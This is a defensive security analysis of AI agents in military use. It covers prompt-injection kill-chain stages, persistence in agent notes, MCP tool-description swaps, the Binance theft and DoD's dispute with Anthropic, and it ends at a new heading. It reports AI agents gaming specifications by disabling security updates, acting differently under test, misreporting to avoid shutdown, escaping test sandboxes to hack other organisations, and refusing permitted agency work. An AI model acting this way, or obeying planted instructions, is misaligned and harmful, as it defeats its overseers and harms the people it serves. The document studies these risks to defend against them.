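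### From a planted sentence to a takeover

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malicious software, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages. The last column of the table shows how many of the 36 incidents and demonstrations they studied, from February 2023 to January 2026, included each stage.

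| Stage | What it would mean for the convoy agent | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The agent fetches a document with planted text in it | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something its training or its operator forbids | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text has the model look up which tools and files it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instruction survives in the retrieval store or the agent's notes | 17 |
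| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The instruction spreads to other agents, or the agent reaches into other systems | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Trucks go to the wrong place, or secrets reach the wrong people | 36 |

Attackers can skip stages of an attack, such as privilege escalation, when the hijacked agent already has the permissions they need. The convoy agent files convoy requests all day, so a planted request for one more convoy breaks no rule that the model learned in training.

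Persistence, more than anything else, lets an attacker go from manipulating an agent to controlling it. An instruction hidden in a newspaper article in the retrieval store reaches the agent only when a question retrieves that article. If the agent copies the instruction into its own notes, it will read it at the start of every session, even after the article is deleted.

Attackers can also plant text that instructs a model to wait for a later event, such as the user typing "thanks", before acting. Researchers have used this technique against designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside text. The instruction stays in the conversation and can influence the agent's next plan.

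An air gap helps most against command and control. In an October 2024 demonstration, planted text made ChatGPT store a memory telling it to keep checking a public website for new commands. Brodt and colleagues point out that such remote control needs both persistence and a route to the internet. On SIPRNet, an enemy could perhaps send new orders through the articles that analysts import, but only slowly and without seeing any reply.

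Lateral movement doesn't require an internet connection. In a March 2024 demonstration, the Morris II worm made email assistants copy the planted text into the messages they sent, and those messages infected the recipients' assistants. The convoy agent, if hijacked, could likewise copy the enemy's text into the remarks box on a request form. If the transport unit also uses an agent to read its requests, that agent would receive the text from a trusted headquarters.

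None of the three cases from 2023 went beyond three stages, while several later ones reached five. Brodt and colleagues give two totals for attacks with four or more stages, at least 21 in one place and at least 15 in another, and their case-by-case table supports the higher total. The sample consists of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so it is poor evidence of how often such attacks happen, though it does suggest that they are possible against widely used products.

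### The confused deputy

The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions. Suppose a headquarters clerk isn't authorized to dispatch trucks, but the convoy agent is. If the clerk asks the agent to send ten trucks to a depot and it obeys, the clerk has bypassed that restriction. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program that acts for other people (the deputy) mistakenly uses its own wide permissions for someone who lacks them.

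*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in April 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate with CISA, NSA and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a commercial example. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took each action.

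The usual remedy is to check the person's permissions as well as the agent's:

allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ what the task needs.

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. Checking the user's permissions stops the clerk from dispatching trucks, but it does not stop the agent from following a planted sentence it reads while working for the transport officer, who is allowed to dispatch them. Only the last set, the actions the task requires, can prevent that, and it is the hardest to define. If the officer asked for a summary of road conditions, the task needs no trucks, so software can block a request to dispatch them. If the officer asked for a convoy, a planted false destination may look like part of the task.

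### The allied guidance of April 2026

The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five kinds.

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | The purchasing agent |
| Design and configuration | Weak choices at set-up let an attacker in or let one spread | A support agent relies on permissions that it checked only at start-up |
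| Behaviour | An agent does something its owners did not intend | An agent told to keep systems running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents invent results, and other agents accept them as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and each logs only its own part |

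The agencies' advice includes well over a hundred measures. Most are familiar security practices, and the agencies want organisations to treat agents as part of ordinary cyber security, not as a separate subject. The measures that matter most for a hijacked agent limit its identity, credentials, tools, operating environment and freedom to act without human involvement.

The agencies also advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They should start small, extend an agent's freedom in steps, and take it back after failures. They should consider whether they could do a repetitive task more simply, or drop it. A web form with a list of approved routes might do much of the convoy agent's work.

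Read literally, this advice would keep agents off classified networks, where hardly any task is non-sensitive. The agencies evidently expect people to use agents for sensitive tasks anyway, since they say agents already support critical missions in defence and recommend safeguards for "high stakes actions". The guidance is not binding, and DoD could reasonably answer that refusing to use agents has risks too. But the advice puts the burden of proof on an office that wants to give an agent access to secret files and the power to move trucks.

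### Harm that no outsider prompted

The agent that disables security updates does so without an attacker's involvement, using a shortcut that meets its goal as written but defeats the goal's purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming, and the agencies treat it as a security risk alongside prompt injection. They also warn that agents may misread vague orders, use individually harmless tools in a harmful sequence, behave differently when they detect a test, or misreport their actions to avoid being shut down.

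*Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that several leading AI companies have disclosed that their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In one case, an OpenAI model attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, though nobody had intended it to.

Filters for planted text are useless when an agent misbehaves on its own initiative, because there is no planted text to find. Tests are also less reassuring if the agent can recognise them. The agencies recommend explicit lists of forbidden acts, adversarial testing, and several independent monitors that compare an agent's reports with the system logs. Limits on permissions work whatever the cause. Without permission to edit the map database, the convoy agent cannot change it, either for an enemy or on its own initiative.

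### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared message format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A call to a tool goes roughly as follows:

1. The user asks a question, and the model decides that it needs a tool, such as a bridge database.
2. The model writes a structured request, and a client program turns it into an MCP message.
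3. An MCP server matches the message to one of its registered tools and runs the tool.
4. The result returns to the model, which reads it along with everything else in the conversation.

The model also reads each tool's description to choose between tools. An attacker who controls a tool can therefore plant text in both the description and the result.

NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that the protocol has spread faster than its security has developed. MCP does not require a server to check who is calling, and many developers leave the check out. It has no standard way to communicate each role's permissions. Access tokens, which let a program use a service, are not required to expire. MCP also leaves most logging to the developer.

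One-time approval is also a weak point, because a server's owner can often change what the server does without asking the user again. In one demonstration, researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that could also read WhatsApp messages. The server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The agent then handed over the user's messages, even though the third-party tool that connected it to WhatsApp was trusted.

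The MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store code, had blanket access to a user's private and public projects, so a hijacked tool could copy private material into public view. Some systems look tools up by name, and an attacker can publish a hostile tool under a trusted tool's name.

NSA recommends choosing maintained software, auditing its code and running servers locally. Each tool should run in a sandbox, a sealed-off space where the tool can access only what it needs. Software should check the inputs to every call and treat every output as untrusted, even from a trusted tool. Messages should carry signatures and expiry times, and logs should record each call's exact inputs and the identities involved. NSA also suggests scanning the network for unauthorised MCP servers and grouping tools by the classification of the data they handle.

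That grouping suits DoD well because its networks are already separate. An air gap also prevents a tool's maker from changing it remotely, but an imported update could still alter the tool for every agent on the network at once. DoD can reduce this risk by approving an exact version of each tool, including the wording of its description, and configuring the server to reject anything else. Message signatures help less against hostile text planted in a document, because a genuine tool will still return that document.

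### Identity and short-lived credentials

If the convoy agent logs on with the transport officer's account, an investigator cannot tell which of them sent the trucks. The allied agencies therefore want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. They also want a registry of approved agents, and the network should refuse any agent or key not in it. An administrator can then cut off one agent without locking out the officer or the other agents.

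Giving an agent a separate identity does not prevent hijacking, because a hijacked agent still has its own keys. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend that agents prove they are running unmodified code. An agent that follows a planted instruction would pass this check, because the instruction changes its input, not its code.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. The agent gets a token for one task, and it expires when the task ends. If the convoy agent does six tasks a day and each takes ten minutes, its tokens are valid for a total of one hour in 24. A token stolen at a random moment will usually have expired soon afterwards.

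Token expiry gives little protection against planted text, because the agent acts on the text during the task, while the token is still valid. An agent that can renew its own token is no safer than one with a permanent token. The service that issues tokens should check each request against the task the user set, and an agent should not be able to widen its own permissions. The agencies also advise checking permissions at every action, since a permission that was right at start-up may be wrong an hour later.

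### Lists of permitted tools

A list of permitted tools is probably the easiest strong limit to impose. If the convoy agent has no tool for sending messages outside the headquarters, no prompt can make it send one. The agencies want the list to specify the approved versions of each tool.

A list of permitted tools fails when one of those tools can do too much. If the agent has a tool that runs any command on the server, the list barely limits it, because commands can do what the tools left off the list would have done. Brodt and colleagues count seven attacks on AI coding assistants among their 21 cases from 2025 and early 2026, and attribute this to the assistants' ability to run code and their access to passwords and keys.

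Narrow tools can also do harm. An agent that arranges convoys needs a convoy tool, and an attacker may only want to send a convoy down the wrong road. Ordinary software can check each request because, unlike prose, it has separate fields for the route, date and number of vehicles. The software can reject routes that are not in the engineers' database and vehicles too heavy for the bridges on their route. This would stop an attacker from sending a 60-tonne vehicle over a bridge rated for 40 tonnes, but not from choosing the worst of the valid routes.

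### Isolation

Isolation means running an agent where it can reach few other systems. The agencies advise putting high-risk agents in separate zones and giving none of them write access to the logs. They also suggest splitting work between agents, so that one reads documents and another acts.

According to Simon Willison, whom Brodt and colleagues quote, an attacker who wants to steal data needs an agent that reads untrusted text, has access to sensitive data, and can communicate with the outside. An intelligence office needs its agents to read hostile text and work with secrets, so it has to restrict their communication. An air gap does much of this, but "outside" can also mean a colleague without access to the right compartment, so the office has to check the labels on messages within the network too.

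An isolated agent still has to receive work and hand over results, and either can carry planted text. Having one agent read and another act therefore helps most when the reading agent can return only a few fixed fields, as in the earlier bridge table. The technical barriers around an agent can also fail, as they did at the companies whose agents broke out of their test environments.

### Human approval

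The agencies want a person to approve any action that is hard to reverse or would cause serious harm if done wrong, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The system's designers should decide which actions those are, because if the agent decided, an attacker could manipulate it into skipping approval.

Approval fatigue is the obvious weakness, since requiring more approvals can reduce the scrutiny each request gets. Suppose the convoy agent files 300 requests a day. An officer who spends a minute on each will need five hours. If one request in 10,000 is hostile, the officer will approve good requests for about a month before seeing a hostile one, and by then may be clicking "approve" without reading.

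Even careful reviewers can miss an attack. Brodt and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits in which planted text made GitHub's coding assistant insert a backdoor that could pass human code review. An officer who reads only the agent's summary of a request is even less able to catch an attack, because the text that hijacked the agent may also have shaped the summary. Ordinary software should copy the route, the load and the source documents directly from the request to the approval screen.

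The best remedy for approval fatigue is to ask the officer less often. The headquarters might automatically approve requests for up to five trucks on rear roads, since a dispatcher can cancel them before departure, and send the officer only requests for larger convoys or for those near the front. A hijacked agent could split 40 trucks into eight requests of five, so the software also has to count the day's total.

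The agencies suggest having several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. This catches random mistakes, but it is less convincing as a defense against planted text if the agents all run on the same model, because a sentence that fools one will often fool the others.

### Shutdown

Somebody must also be able to stop an agent that is already doing harm. They should be able to do this from outside the agent, by cancelling its credentials or cutting its network connection, because a hijacked agent may ignore a request to stop.

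Shutting down a hijacked agent helps only after somebody notices the problem, and it cannot undo earlier harm, such as a spy reading a message or a convoy reaching the wrong bridge. If the planted instruction remains in the agent's notes, the agent will follow it again after a restart, so administrators need to clear or restore its memory first. An enemy can also exploit a system that shuts agents down automatically. If a suspicious sentence is enough to shut down the convoy agent, an enemy can stop the convoys by planting one.

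### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, after hijacking one of its AI tools. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft, urges crypto industry to*). North Korea denies the accusation.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence from Binance's own report:

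- In June an engineer on the team that handles Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
- In September a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test with malicious software in it.
- On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
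- On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of one currency, and they then moved on to others.

People disagree about how much AI mattered. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) emphasizes staff who write software with AI, because the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool when the tampered program arrived.

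Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues more narrowly in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool. The poisoned software, fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad permission to deploy code were all old methods that didn't need a model.

Segal's account fits the sequence best. The first engineer could have downloaded the same tampered program for any other reason, and Zhao's remark doesn't explain any of the steps. It is harder to judge how much the internal tool contributed. Constantin's report doesn't establish whether the attackers planted instructions for the tool or simply used it as the engineer could have. If they simply used it, the tool may have been a confused deputy, with access the engineer lacked, or it may only have been a convenience.

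The theft is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection but stronger evidence about permissions. The attackers used the AI tool nine days before the theft. Credentials that expired daily would have forced them to keep stealing new ones, though they might have done so from the computers they controlled. A narrower deployment permission might have stopped them. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials.

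### Agents that defend the Army's networks

Four minutes is also too short for most approval procedures, which is the Army's main argument for defensive agents that act on their own. Its Project Griffin aims to build a system of agents called IRON, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node. The agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders automatically through existing security software such as Microsoft Defender. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said they would respond alongside a human operator or "perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

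Earlier in 2026, fifteen technology companies helped DoD work through a scenario in which an enemy launches thousands of autonomous attacks at once. If a person needed two minutes to approve each response, 20 people would take an hour and 40 minutes to deal with a thousand attacks, and the attackers would have finished long before then.

Officials want some of the same limits as the allied agencies. In its request to industry, as Lawrence describes it, the Army asks for a complete record of every action, an "undo" function, and a master switch that stops pending actions within seconds. Administrators would also set confidence thresholds for how sure the system must be before it takes a given level of action. Wayne Sok, an Army product manager, asked companies to help keep the agents from becoming a way in for attackers.

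Confidence thresholds are hard to set because attacks are rare compared with ordinary events. Suppose the sensors report 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks, and the system catches all 10 but wrongly reacts to 0.1% of the rest. It will then act against about 100 innocent machines or users a day, and about 91% of its actions will be mistakes. An enemy could cause more of these mistakes by making a healthy server look infected, so that the Army's agents disconnect it. Defensive agents also have to read text that intruders write, including file names and emails, so an intruder can plant instructions in that text.

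Army Cyber Command is also developing agents in Task Force Lexington, a unit it set up in April. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that the task force has planned an entire cyber protection team of agents. The agents train in a sandbox, humans check and retrain them, and they have gradually begun to work in the Army's part of DoD's network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that none "have strayed to this point". This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the agents have narrow roles and the command can count only the failures it notices.

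Eubank said the command treats each agent like a human operator and reduces the guardrails as the agent learns. The allied agencies recommend a similarly gradual approach, but they had low-risk tasks in mind, and defending a military network is not low-risk. They also caution that rules made for people do not always work for agents. Unlike a new soldier, an agent can have a hundred copies that make the same mistake in the same minute. An agent may also follow instructions found in a file name, which a soldier is unlikely to do.

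Acting quickly is easiest to justify when the action is easy to reverse. An agent that blocks an address or disconnects a laptop may save the network, and a person can restore the connection in minutes if the agent was wrong. This reasoning does not apply to wiping a server, which would destroy evidence and perhaps the only copy of some records. Even the effects of a disconnection cannot always be reversed. The Army can reconnect a fire support computer after ten minutes, but the unit that was calling for artillery will still have lost that time.

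## Operating when links, suppliers or equipment are lost

Enemy jamming can cut a brigade's link home for hours or days. Its staff can then use only the model, documents and accounts already stored in their truck. DoD usually puts confidentiality and integrity first when it plans security for AI, but it also expects these systems to be available, because soldiers rely on them for timely information during operations.

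### The model in the truck

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on how many there are and how far the developer has compressed them:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

| Weights in the model | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

A rugged laptop with 24 GB of graphics memory can run the smallest of these models but not the middle one, even when compressed. A server with eight large graphics processors could hold the trillion-weight model at 4 bits, but it would draw about 10 kilowatts, and the generator's heat and noise would help an enemy find the truck. DoD seems to have published few results from field trials on such hardware, so it is hard to judge how much worse the answers get when the staff switch to a small model.

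Security may get worse too. The truck will probably run an open model, because few companies hand over the weights of their best proprietary ones. In Google DeepMind's swarm tests, the open models resisted far fewer attacks than the best proprietary model. However, all the open models tested came from Chinese companies, and DoD is unlikely to use them. Other open models may do better.

It is unclear how much compression itself weakens a model's resistance to planted instructions. Rounding the weights changes every calculation slightly, so a model that only just ignored a planted instruction might follow it afterwards. If the full model follows planted instructions in 9 of 200 test documents and the compressed one in 14, the difference could easily be chance. Testers would need about 1,400 documents for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size.

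### Old documents, stolen cards and missing logs

The retrieval store stops receiving updates when the link fails, so its entries start to go out of date. If each entry about a bridge has a 2% chance per day of becoming wrong, about 18% will be wrong after ten days and 45% after thirty. The model will quote them as fluently as before. The application should therefore show the date of every passage it uses and apply different age limits to different subjects, since a bridge survey may be good for weeks but a reported enemy position may be useless after an hour.

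Accounts are harder to manage when a post is cut off from headquarters. If someone steals a clerk's card, headquarters can cancel it within the hour, but the post's server will keep accepting the card because the cancellation can't get through. Credentials that expire after 24 hours would limit the damage, but they would lock out the whole staff on the second day of a blackout. One compromise is to let the post's security officer cancel and renew cards, with a second officer to confirm. This works if somebody at the post notices the theft, but not if only headquarters knows that a user is a spy.

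While the link is down, the server can't send its logs to headquarters, but it can make tampering detectable with very little bandwidth. Each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so the newest hash depends on the entire history. That hash fits in a short radio message. If the post manages to send one every hour, an intruder who rewrites Tuesday's entries on Thursday can't make them match the hashes headquarters already has. However, headquarters can't read the entries until the link returns, so it can't spot an attack in progress.

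### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which an enemy can use a flaw before the defenders close it:

window = time to detect + fix + test + transfer + reconnect.

The table shows this calculation in days, using illustrative figures, for a flaw that lets planted text through. The last row assumes that the model reads one hostile document a day during the window and that each document has an independent 5% chance of working.

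| Step | Commercial cloud | Secret data centre | Disconnected unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the flaw | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Fix it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test the fix | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Transfer it | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Reconnect | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 4 | 15 | 29 |
| Chance that at least one attack works | 19% | 54% | 77% |

Detection takes longer on the secret network partly because the supplier can't help. For example, Anthropic could not see what DoD staff typed into Claude or access the risk scores that a monitoring program recorded for each prompt, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in a lawsuit between Anthropic and DoD.

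A faster fix from the supplier would hardly help the secret data centre or the unit. Cutting the test from seven days to two would help more, shortening the window to 10 days for the data centre and 24 for the unit. The unit's longest wait is for a link, and the length of that wait may depend on luck. If the link opens for an hour on day 14 and DoD approves the fix on day 15, the unit has to wait for the next opening.

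The size of a fix also matters when links are slow. Conventional software can often take a small patch, but the court found it undisputed that a Claude model cannot be updated this way. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one entirely. Sending a compressed 70-billion-weight model over a 2-megabit-per-second satellite link would take about 39 hours. A small add-on with 0.4% as many weights, at 16 bits each, would take under 40 minutes, and a new filter rule less than a second. Suppliers supporting units at the front should therefore look first for a fix outside the weights, even if a new model would be better.

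Until a fix arrives, the local commander can limit what an attacker gains by removing the model's access to tools or having staff stop loading captured documents. Neither step needs a link, but the staff have to know about the flaw, so a one-line radio warning may help more than the fix itself.

### Flooding the server with costly questions

Some questions take a language model far longer than others. Suppose the truck's server writes 50 tokens a second and handles one request at a time. An ordinary answer of 250 tokens takes 5 seconds, so the server can answer 720 requests an hour. If an attacker gets the model to reason for 20,000 tokens, that request takes 400 seconds, and nine such requests occupy the server for an hour.

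An attacker needs an account to send such questions directly. Without one, the attacker can get the same effect by planting text, such as a document that contains a puzzle and an instruction to solve it before answering. The analyst would notice only that the system was slow.

A commercial cloud can usually add servers, so the attack mainly raises the customer's bill. The truck has no spare servers and limited fuel. Its best protection is a cap on the length of each answer. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, no request takes more than 20 seconds, so the attacker needs 180 requests an hour to block everyone else. The cap will also cut off answers to some honest questions that need long reasoning. The server can also limit each user to a share of its time and reserve some capacity for urgent work such as medical evacuation.

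### False reports while the unit is alone

A unit without a link has fewer ways to check the information it receives. The enemy can send false reports from a captured radio, set up decoys for drones to photograph, or broadcast false satellite navigation signals that shift the positions its sensors record.

Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that the north bridge is down, and then a friendly unit radios that it is. If the unit correctly reports a fallen bridge 90% of the time and wrongly reports a standing bridge as fallen 5% of the time, the chance rises to 67%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the enemy has the radio and would send this message whether or not the bridge was down. Then the chance rises to only 30%. A model that turns the message into "the north bridge is down" hides this difference from the officer who has to choose a route.

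As with other reports, the application should keep each claim attached to its source and mark claims that nobody has confirmed. The staff can then challenge the sender by voice, or ask a second unit that can see the bridge. The second unit has to report what it observed itself, because if both units heard about the bridge on the same radio channel, their agreement adds almost no evidence.

### Merging the two sets of data

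When the link returns, the truck and headquarters each have documents that the other lacks, and some of the truck's may be enemy fabrications. Copying everything both ways would spread these to every analyst on the secret network. A safer order is:

1. The truck receives the list of cancelled accounts and keys before anything else, then the security fixes.
2. Headquarters collects the logs and compares them with the hashes it received by radio.
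3. The truck's new documents go into a separate store that the main model does not search.
4. Software flags every report from a radio or account that the enemy may have controlled at the time. A valid signature doesn't clear such a report, since the enemy had the key.
5. Where the two stores disagree, both versions stay, with their sources, until a person chooses.
6. Notes that an agent wrote for itself stay out of the main system unless somebody has read them, because they may hold planted instructions.

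Many databases would resolve the conflicts in step 5 by keeping the newest version. That is risky after jamming, because military computers often set their clocks by satellite navigation signals. An enemy who has moved a clock forward could make a false load limit look newer than the engineers' correction.

Keeping the truck's reports in a separate store can delay their use. They may be the most recent information anyone has about the front, and headquarters will want them at once. Analysts could search them on request, with a warning, while the checks continue.

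### Working without the model

Staff who distrust the model, or have lost access to it, need another way to do the work. For the bridge question, this could be a printed list of bridges and their load limits, a paper map and a radio call to the engineers.

The logistics headquarters in the earlier example rated availability low because its staff could go back to searching by hand. That may stop being true as they come to depend on the assistant. If each person gets 50 answers a day, and finding an answer by hand takes ten minutes, the same work would take each of them more than eight hours. The staff would have to drop most of the questions, so the headquarters should decide beforehand which ones matter and raise the availability rating. The reviews DoD recommends check for new types of data, so they could easily miss a growing dependence on the system.

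Manual skills fade without practice. A headquarters that switches the assistant off for one unannounced day a month would learn how long the work takes without it and whether the printed list is still correct. It should also name the person who may order the assistant switched off during an operation, so that an officer who suspects planted false information doesn't need permission from a distant office that the radio can't reach.

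### When the enemy captures the truck

How much an enemy gets from a captured server depends mainly on whether it is running. If it is off, the weights, documents and logs are encrypted on the disk. A security chip holds the key and releases it only if the startup software is unaltered and an officer supplies a physical token and a code. An enemy without the token and code cannot read the data.

When a server is running, its weights are unlocked, and both the weights and the key are in memory. An enemy who captures the server and keeps the power on can try to read them with devices like those researchers have used against Intel's and AMD's chips. If the staff left a session open, the enemy can also enter commands through it.

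Tamper response is meant to close this gap. Sensors in the case detect someone opening it, drilling into it or changing its temperature or voltage, and a small battery keeps them working when the main power is off. When a sensor trips, the chip erases the key. This is almost instant because a key is about 32 bytes, whereas overwriting 35 GB of weights at 500 MB per second takes 70 seconds. The server must also clear its memory or cut its power, because memory holds decrypted copies of the weights.

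Rough roads and nearby shelling can trip the sensors by accident and leave the brigade without its model. Headquarters can hold a spare key, but a unit without a link can't get it. An officer in a different vehicle could carry the spare instead, but the enemy might capture both vehicles. A timer that erases the key unless someone enters a code every 12 hours can also lock the brigade out by accident, because exhausted people forget.

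An enemy with a working device could learn:

- what the documents contain, and what the staff have been asking about;
- which kinds of document the store accepts, and which planted sentences the model obeys;
- whatever the model memorised in training on military text;
- how to log on to other systems, if the device holds credentials for them.

Careful preparation limits most of this. The truck should carry only documents for its own sector, and no credentials that work elsewhere without a fresh check. It can also encrypt its logs with a public key while the private key stays at headquarters, so that the server can write log entries but can't read them back. The staff could then no longer search their old questions, which seems a minor loss.

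Once headquarters learns of the capture, it can cancel the device's accounts, but the enemy keeps what it has learned about how the model behaves. Every other truck with the same model is now easier to attack, and replacing the model in all of them could take weeks.

### DoD's removal of Anthropic's models

A unit can also lose its model because of a dispute between DoD and the supplier. In autumn 2025 DoD asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and when it passed he ordered DoD to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 5 March DoD's chief information officer gave DoD organisations 180 days to remove the company's products.

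DoD holds that a supplier must not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected DoD to phone them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

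Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that it has never objected to a particular operation. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that DoD could simply stop buying the model if it didn't trust it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once DoD has deployed it. The limits on use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. DoD and its cloud providers also test each new model before they approve it. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

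Distrust of a supplier is reasonable in principle, because any new version could contain a backdoor that tests miss. A model can also refuse work because of its training, without anyone disabling it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to solve the problem. A unit without a link could not have waited for that fix. But testing can find many such refusals before deployment, and the risk exists with every supplier's models.

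The courts have disagreed, partly because DoD used two different laws.

| Court | Law | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in San Francisco | Section 3252 of Title 10, on DoD's purchases for national security systems | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful, as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and on other grounds |
| Federal appeals court in Washington | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2-1 |

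The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to reconsider the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The designation under the second law stands for now, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

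The removal shows how long it takes to change suppliers. The 180 days ended on 1 September. Vincent reported that on 10 September about a tenth of the classified work still had to move, though the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. This was close to the best case, because DoD chose the timing, the old models kept running during the move, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help. If a supplier went bankrupt or someone found a backdoor in its model, DoD might have to stop using the model the same day.

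### Whether a second model helps

Michael has concluded that DoD should use several suppliers. Breaking Defense quoted him calling it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He told reporters in September that relying on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. DoD has applied this lesson to its unclassified networks too. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that GenAI.mil gained two more families of models on 31 August.

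The usual argument for a spare is arithmetical. If each of two models is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, at least one is available

1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the time.

If each model is down 5% of the time, adding a second that fails independently cuts the time without any model from 36 hours to less than two in a 30-day month. But two models in the same truck share a generator, a server and a logon system. Suppose such shared causes account for four of the five percentage points. Both models are then down together at least 4% of the time, or about 29 hours a month. Models from different companies on GenAI.mil also share a portal, and a fault there could cut off all of them.

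The right spare depends on the failure the unit wants to survive. A second truck carrying the same model helps if the first truck's generator breaks or a shell hits it. A second company's model on the same server helps if the first supplier withdraws or somebody finds a backdoor in its model.

The same arithmetic applies to planted text. An attack transfers if text written to fool one model also fools another. Transfer is plausible because companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same public text, and some train on each other's output. Attacks written in the style of a model's own reasoning, for example, worked on both open models and OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The table assumes that each model fails 5% of the time and is fooled by 5% of planted documents.

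| | Independent | Four of the five points shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model available | 99.75% | 96% |
| Both models available | 90.25% | 94% |
| Planted text fools at least one | 9.75% | 6% |
| Planted text fools both | 0.25% | 4% |

The headquarters therefore has to choose whether the second model is a backup or a check on the first. If the application accepts an answer from whichever model is running, the service is more reliable, but an enemy has more chances to plant text that works, since it can fool either model. If both models must agree before the application acts, planted text succeeds less often, but work stops whenever either model is down. One answer is probably enough for a question about road surfaces, but an agent that dispatches convoys should need both models to agree.

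An office can measure the overlap by giving both models the same 200 test documents and counting the ones that fool both. If each model fails on 10 and the failures are independent, the models will share about one failure in every two such tests. If they share eight in a single test, the second model adds little protection against planted text, and a check in ordinary software, such as comparing the route with the engineers' database, is likely to add more. Neither model will catch a false load limit if both read it in the same retrieval store and nothing there contradicts it.

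## Testing, monitoring and recovery after an attack

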